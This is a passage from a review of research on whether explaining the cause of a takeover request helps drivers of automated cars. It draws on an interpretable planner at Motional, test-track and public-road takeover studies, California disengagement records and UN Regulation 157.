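Later researchers have tackled the harder problem of extracting a faithful reason from a network that has learned to drive. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a real car from the company Motional. The car's planner, which learned from 80 hours of human driving, considers 146 possible paths at a time and scores each by how closely it resembles what a human would do.

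The researchers replaced the last scoring step with two new ones. A classifier *C* converts the network's internal description *z* of a path into readings for labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new scoring step *R′* then uses only these readings:

*score = R′(C(z))*

The car follows the path with the highest score, and a screen shows the readings as percentages. The labels therefore help cause the decision, rather than being an explanation that another program adds afterwards. In simulation, the change affected driving performance by less than 1%.

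In tests at closed sites, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The experienced safety driver blamed the cone, but the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with a similar reading. The driver's diagnosis was wrong, and the explanation had suggested a different cause.

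In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and gradually became more cautious, switching on the automation at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist and a separate set of safety rules had stopped the car.

These are only a few events with one safety driver, and the researchers didn't time any takeovers. But they show that a driver can use a learned system's explanation to discover a failure the system hasn't recognised. None of the scripted experiments could show that, because the experimenters already knew the failure.

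Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the labels show only that the planner treated the scene like ones with a stopped vehicle, not why it did so. They trace raised readings for this label on a large test track to problems in the part of the system that proposes paths. A driver who concluded that the cameras were detecting vehicles that weren't there might therefore be wrong about the underlying fault.

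The classifier's labels were also usually wrong, with an average precision of 23% on driving data that the researchers had kept out of training. A wrong label can still be faithful if the planner acts on it, but a driver who keeps seeing false labels may stop looking at them. Labels that are faithful to the planner also may not explain what the car does. In the cyclist test, they couldn't explain why the car stopped, because the safety rules had overruled the planner.

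Another demonstration, in which the car stopped near parked vehicles, used a simpler version of the system where the classifier ran alongside the original planner without influencing its decisions. Its labels matched the car's behaviour, but the design didn't guarantee that they were the cause.

The researchers then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the planner's explanation, and the others saw the general statement that the car had learned from human experts. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken diagnosis on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.37 with the planner's explanation and 5.46 with the general statement.

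People clearly took the explanation into account. But anyone who reads that the car detected a stopped vehicle will probably stop blaming the cone, whether or not the explanation is true. A third group given a plausible but false explanation would have shown whether people can tell a false explanation from a true one. If they can't, explanations improve fault diagnosis only when they are correct.

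### Explanations written by language models

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could turn such labels into ordinary sentences or write an explanation from the car's data. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) are developing the second approach in *WIP: From Detection to Explanation*. They give a language model structured data from the vehicle and the official US manual on road signs and markings. The model reasons step by step about whether an anomaly is an ordinary sensor error or deliberate tampering. The work is still in progress and doesn't address how drivers would respond to the explanations during a takeover.

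*How LLM-Awareness and Explanation Format Shape Driver Experience During AV Anomalies* (2025) examines whether the experience of people in the car depends on the format of the explanation and on knowing that a language model is involved. Kaufman's experiment suggests that this experience can change even when the driving doesn't. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes a preliminary framework in which a language model would adapt its explanations to the user's expertise and to the urgency of the situation. The framework is based on observations in instrumented vehicles and interviews after the drives.

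A well-written explanation can still be unfaithful. If the language model receives only the perception system's output, it will describe the phantom vehicle as if it were real. If it also receives the camera images, it may detect that the road is empty, but its explanation of why the planner braked will be a guess. A more capable model will produce better guesses, but they will still be guesses unless it has access to what happened inside the planner.

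An independent check of the road images could also reveal faults the car would otherwise miss. If the planner's readings indicate a stopped vehicle but the language model finds none in the images, the car could treat the disagreement as a warning and request a takeover while there is still time. The explanation "Possible false detection ahead" would be more honest, though less satisfying, than a confident story about a cone.

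Researchers can check a written explanation the way Kenny's team checked the driver's guess, by removing the supposed cause and running the same stretch of road again. If the language model's explanation is that the car stopped because of the cone, but the car still stops without it, the explanation was wrong, even if the driver found it convincing.

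## Evidence from test tracks, public roads and cars on sale

Almost all the experiments so far took place in simulators, where a bad takeover can't hurt anyone. A Swedish study on a test track and a Dutch study on public roads tested takeover requests in real cars, but neither told drivers the reason for the request. They show how drivers respond to a request alone, how much extra time helps and whether drivers look for a reason, but not whether giving the reason makes takeovers faster or safer.

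### Nine more seconds on a test track

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) tested early and late takeover requests in a real car near Gothenburg. Their analysis covers 48 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. In this Wizard of Oz study, a person in the back seat controlled the car with a hidden wheel and pedals when the automation seemed to be on. Meanwhile, drivers could use a phone, a magazine or a tablet.

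After 30 minutes, a stationary car-shaped balloon blocked the lane. Drivers could see it briefly from a crest, about 11 to 8 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle in front then hid it until swerving aside, which left drivers about three seconds.

One group got a takeover request 9 seconds before the obstacle and another got it 18 seconds before. A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, so they steered throughout and got no request. Each request was a tone and the words "Autopilot ending". To take over, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The table gives estimated average times after the request.

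| Action | Request 9 s ahead | Request 18 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.78 s | 0.76 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Start of the last unbroken look at the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Only the last row shows a clear difference. Drivers who got the early request had twice as much time but took about as long to get ready, so they had most of the extra time left to attend to the road. Nobody crashed, but the early group began to steer 3.2 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 2.5 seconds in the late group and 2.8 seconds with cruise control. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the 0.7 seconds or so between the early and late groups.

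The brief view from the crest probably explains much of this gain. On average, drivers given the early request first looked at the road about 15 seconds before the obstacle, while those given the late request looked up less than six seconds before it, when the vehicle in front was already hiding it. Twelve of the 16 drivers in the early group reported seeing the obstacle before the vehicle in front swerved, compared with six of 17 in the late group.

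Nine extra seconds therefore let most drivers find the cause for themselves, and an early explanation has to do better than the extra time alone. But time helps a driver find the cause only if it is visible. She could watch the road for 18 seconds without learning that a sensor had failed.

The published results on braking are inconsistent. According to the abstract, the early group braked sooner, even before the vehicle in front swerved. But in the detailed results, nine of the ten drivers who braked in the late group did so before the swerve, while five of the seven who braked in the early group did so after it. Only the early group slowed down on average, so the counts for the two groups may have been swapped.

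Three drivers in the early group needed ten seconds or more to switch the automation off, and an explanation probably would not have helped them. Two failed to work the buttons on their first attempt. The third had her feet up on the seat and had to put away a phone and a notebook. Slow drivers have more time to take in a message, as the timing argument implied, but some are slow for reasons unrelated to understanding.

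Pipkorn and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier experiment that used the same scenario. In that experiment, drivers supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system that gave no warning, and about a third of them crashed. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand about the system's limits, including the situations in which they would have to act, but those who crashed had still not realised that they needed to. In Pipkorn and colleagues' own experiment, where drivers received a takeover request, 32 of 33 understood that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves.

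The comparison is loose, because the cruise-control drivers also avoided the obstacle without any request. Still, it suggests that the most useful message a car can give a driver is that the driver is now in control.

### Drivers look at the display before the road

In the Swedish study, 26 of the 33 drivers who got a takeover request looked at the instrument display first. They did so within 0.8 seconds on average, more than two seconds before they looked at the road. If the display named the cause in two words, drivers could therefore read it in time to guide their first look outside. The spoken cue in the earlier fog example finished at 1.3 seconds, so text might be no slower than speech.

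A longer text would be riskier. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that some drivers in the late group reacted slowly to the obstacle because they glanced away from the road after the request.

The position of the display also matters. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 people in a simulator that signalled takeovers with a sound and an icon on the central console. Half reported that they had not seen the icon. The results also suggest that takeovers should not be judged by drivers' own reports. The car drifted out of its lane in 69% of cases, yet all the drivers except one described their takeover as successful.

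### Driving examiners who asked why

The best road evidence that drivers want a reason comes from Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* The participants were eight professional assessors who train Dutch driving examiners. Each sat behind a partition in the back of a car, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a professional driver drove through real traffic jams.

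An experimenter triggered the takeover requests with a concealed keyboard. A tablet turned orange for a non-urgent request or red for an urgent one, and a chime sounded. Neither type of request included a reason. The assessors responded by pressing two buttons, and they thought aloud throughout.

They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, four of which were escalations of earlier ones. That is about one new request every seven minutes. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the system was leaving large gaps or holding up traffic.

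When the assessors couldn't see what had triggered a takeover request, they looked for the cause. One described asking, "Why does he ask that?" and then "What am I doing wrong?" Another suspected a nearby motorcyclist, and a third decided it was the traffic lights. A fourth worked out that the car had not exceeded its speed limit of 60 km/h, found no other cause and took over anyway.

These guesses are attempts at fault diagnosis, but the published results don't show how many of the guesses were right. The experimenters would have known, because they triggered the requests themselves, for events such as roadworks, tunnels or motorcycles. They could also issue requests at random to imitate unexpected system events. An assessor who found no reason on the road for a random request had diagnosed it correctly.

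A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, sorted the transcripts into five themes:

- checking the surroundings immediately
- understanding why the car made the request
- taking over voluntarily to keep traffic flowing
- continuing to supervise the system
- knowing which mode the car is in and how to operate the controls

The second theme, a need to know why, is somewhat uncertain. The researchers had asked the model for "human requirements", which could have led it to interpret puzzled remarks as needs. When they tried the task with three other models, one also produced a need to know why, one produced a broader theme about transparency and predictability, and one produced nothing equivalent. In an earlier version of the paper, Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the model with the broader theme, so the need to know why had no separate heading. The remarks are genuine, since a researcher checked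 every quotation against the recordings, but those under this theme come from only four of the eight assessors.

Eight people are enough to discover a common concern. If 30% of all such assessors would raise it, the chance that at least one of eight does is

*1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94*

But a sample of eight is too small to tell whether 30% or 70% of assessors share the concern, let alone how many ordinary drivers do. These participants judge other people's driving for a living, and the researchers had asked them to comment on everything they noticed. They also mostly kept watching the road. According to the published paper, they had been told they didn't need to, but the earlier version describes monitoring the system as their primary task. If the earlier version is accurate, they may have watched the road only because they were following instructions.

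The study also can't show whether being given a reason would have improved participants' driving, because pressing the buttons only changed the screen while the professional driver in front kept driving.

Even so, the assessors' remarks fit the prediction that a cue about the cause helps most when the driver can't see it. A driver who hears a chime in a calm traffic jam may search for a danger that doesn't exist. If the request included the reason, that the permitted stretch of motorway was ending, she could stop searching and drive. Bazilinskyy and colleagues instead propose that driving tests require candidates to identify the cause of a request, or at least to look for it. That skill would remain useful even if requests included reasons, because the reasons could be wrong.

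### Why test drivers seem so fast

People seem to take over much faster on real roads than in simulators, judging by manufacturers' records. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. Each manufacturer's mean time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average across published experiments. The records apparently come from *“Human” Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019), which analysed tests of automated cars in California from 2014 to 2017.

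The average is a poor guide to the slowest company. A simple average of four means with that range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the 1.14 figure must give more weight to companies with more takeovers. The slowest company therefore accounted for at most about one takeover in seven.

More importantly, the drivers were not ordinary Level 3 users. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) write in *Autonomous Vehicles* that, in an early batch of the Californian reports, the companies employed trained test drivers who stayed constantly alert and had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary.

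Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise reaction times, which averaged 0.83 and 0.84 seconds after system failures. Mercedes-Benz supplied 487 of these 652 times. Its cars handed over control, or their drivers took it, almost once a mile, so the drivers had little reason to turn to another activity such as reading. Nearly all the failures (639) happened on urban streets, whereas most simulator experiments use motorways.

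California's rule also defined reaction time differently, as the time from when the car alerted the driver to a technology failure until the driver "assumed manual control". That wording doesn't make clear whether a hand on the wheel was enough or the driver had to steer or brake, and the measured time can differ by seconds depending on which is used.

The Californian times therefore show how fast an alert professional can respond. Dixit and colleagues point out that these times almost match the 0.82 seconds that drivers in another study took to brake in a test vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019) makes a similar comparison with data from 2015 to 2017. Dinges and Durisek note that only early versions of California's annual report required companies to state takeover times.

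The records don't show whether giving drivers a reason helps, either. Average times were similar for system failures, weather and other road users, but this compares causes rather than messages about them. There were also only 10 or 11 cases each for weather and road users.

Google reported 69 silent failures, in which the test driver had to take over for safety without a request from the car. The company simulated what would have happened if these alert drivers had not taken over, and 13 of the 69 cases ended in a collision.

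Favaro and colleagues list a fairer comparison, by Eriksson and colleagues (2017), which used the same task in both settings. Drivers without a secondary task took 4.56 seconds to complete a takeover in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla. If all takeovers were a third faster in real cars, a typical simulator time of 2.7 seconds would become 1.8 seconds. The driver in the earlier fog example could not have acted on the spoken cue any sooner than that, so a cue that saves time in a simulator might save none on the road.

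However, one comparison is too little to support a general correction, and the procedure for taking over can matter more than the setting. The Swedish drivers needed more than four seconds even in a real car, partly because of the buttons. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite road studies in which drivers got faster over several rides, and one in which drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to normal after a takeover request. An explanation that starts five seconds after a takeover would still compete with the road for the driver's attention.

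### What the rules require and what is on sale

UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation for motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum to 130 km/h. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the higher limit applies only to systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to safety.

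According to the introduction to the regulation, in the text hosted by MarkLines, built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as a takeover request begins. If the driver doesn't respond appropriately, the car must be able to come to a stop. The driver can override the system at any time.

Blanking the film a driver is watching is a strong signal in itself, and it frees the screen to show a cue to the cause of the takeover request. But it doesn't help a driver who is looking at a magazine or her own phone.

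According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the car should escalate the request after four seconds, for example with a more rapid tone, and may begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk only after ten seconds. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

The escalated alarm would sound over the last words of the earlier 11-word fog explanation, but "Thick fog" would end more than two seconds before the alarm.

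The regulation may also leave drivers with different limits to learn in different cars. According to the earlier version of the Dutch paper, the rules don't themselves ban automated driving at night, in rain, in tunnels or at roadworks. Each manufacturer must state its own system's limits. One car might then request a takeover on a wet road where another wouldn't, and a driver who had learned the limits of one could be wrong about the other. A cause cue would at least show her which limit the car had reached.

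Level 3 cars are becoming harder to buy. Bazilinskyy and colleagues loosely based their coloured screens on two commercial Level 3 systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot. But they report that some manufacturers have paused Level 3 because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which it works. They cite reports from August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its programme, and from February 2026 that the updated BMW 7 Series would lose the feature. At least some of the manufacturers that paused plan to bring Level 3 back or move straight to Level 4.

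The pauses also make it harder to test explanations in everyday use. A manufacturer with Level 3 cars on the road could add the cause to the takeover request in half of them and compare how the two groups of owners take over. With few such cars in use, researchers will depend on Wizard of Oz vehicles, in which a few dozen people each make one or a few takeovers.
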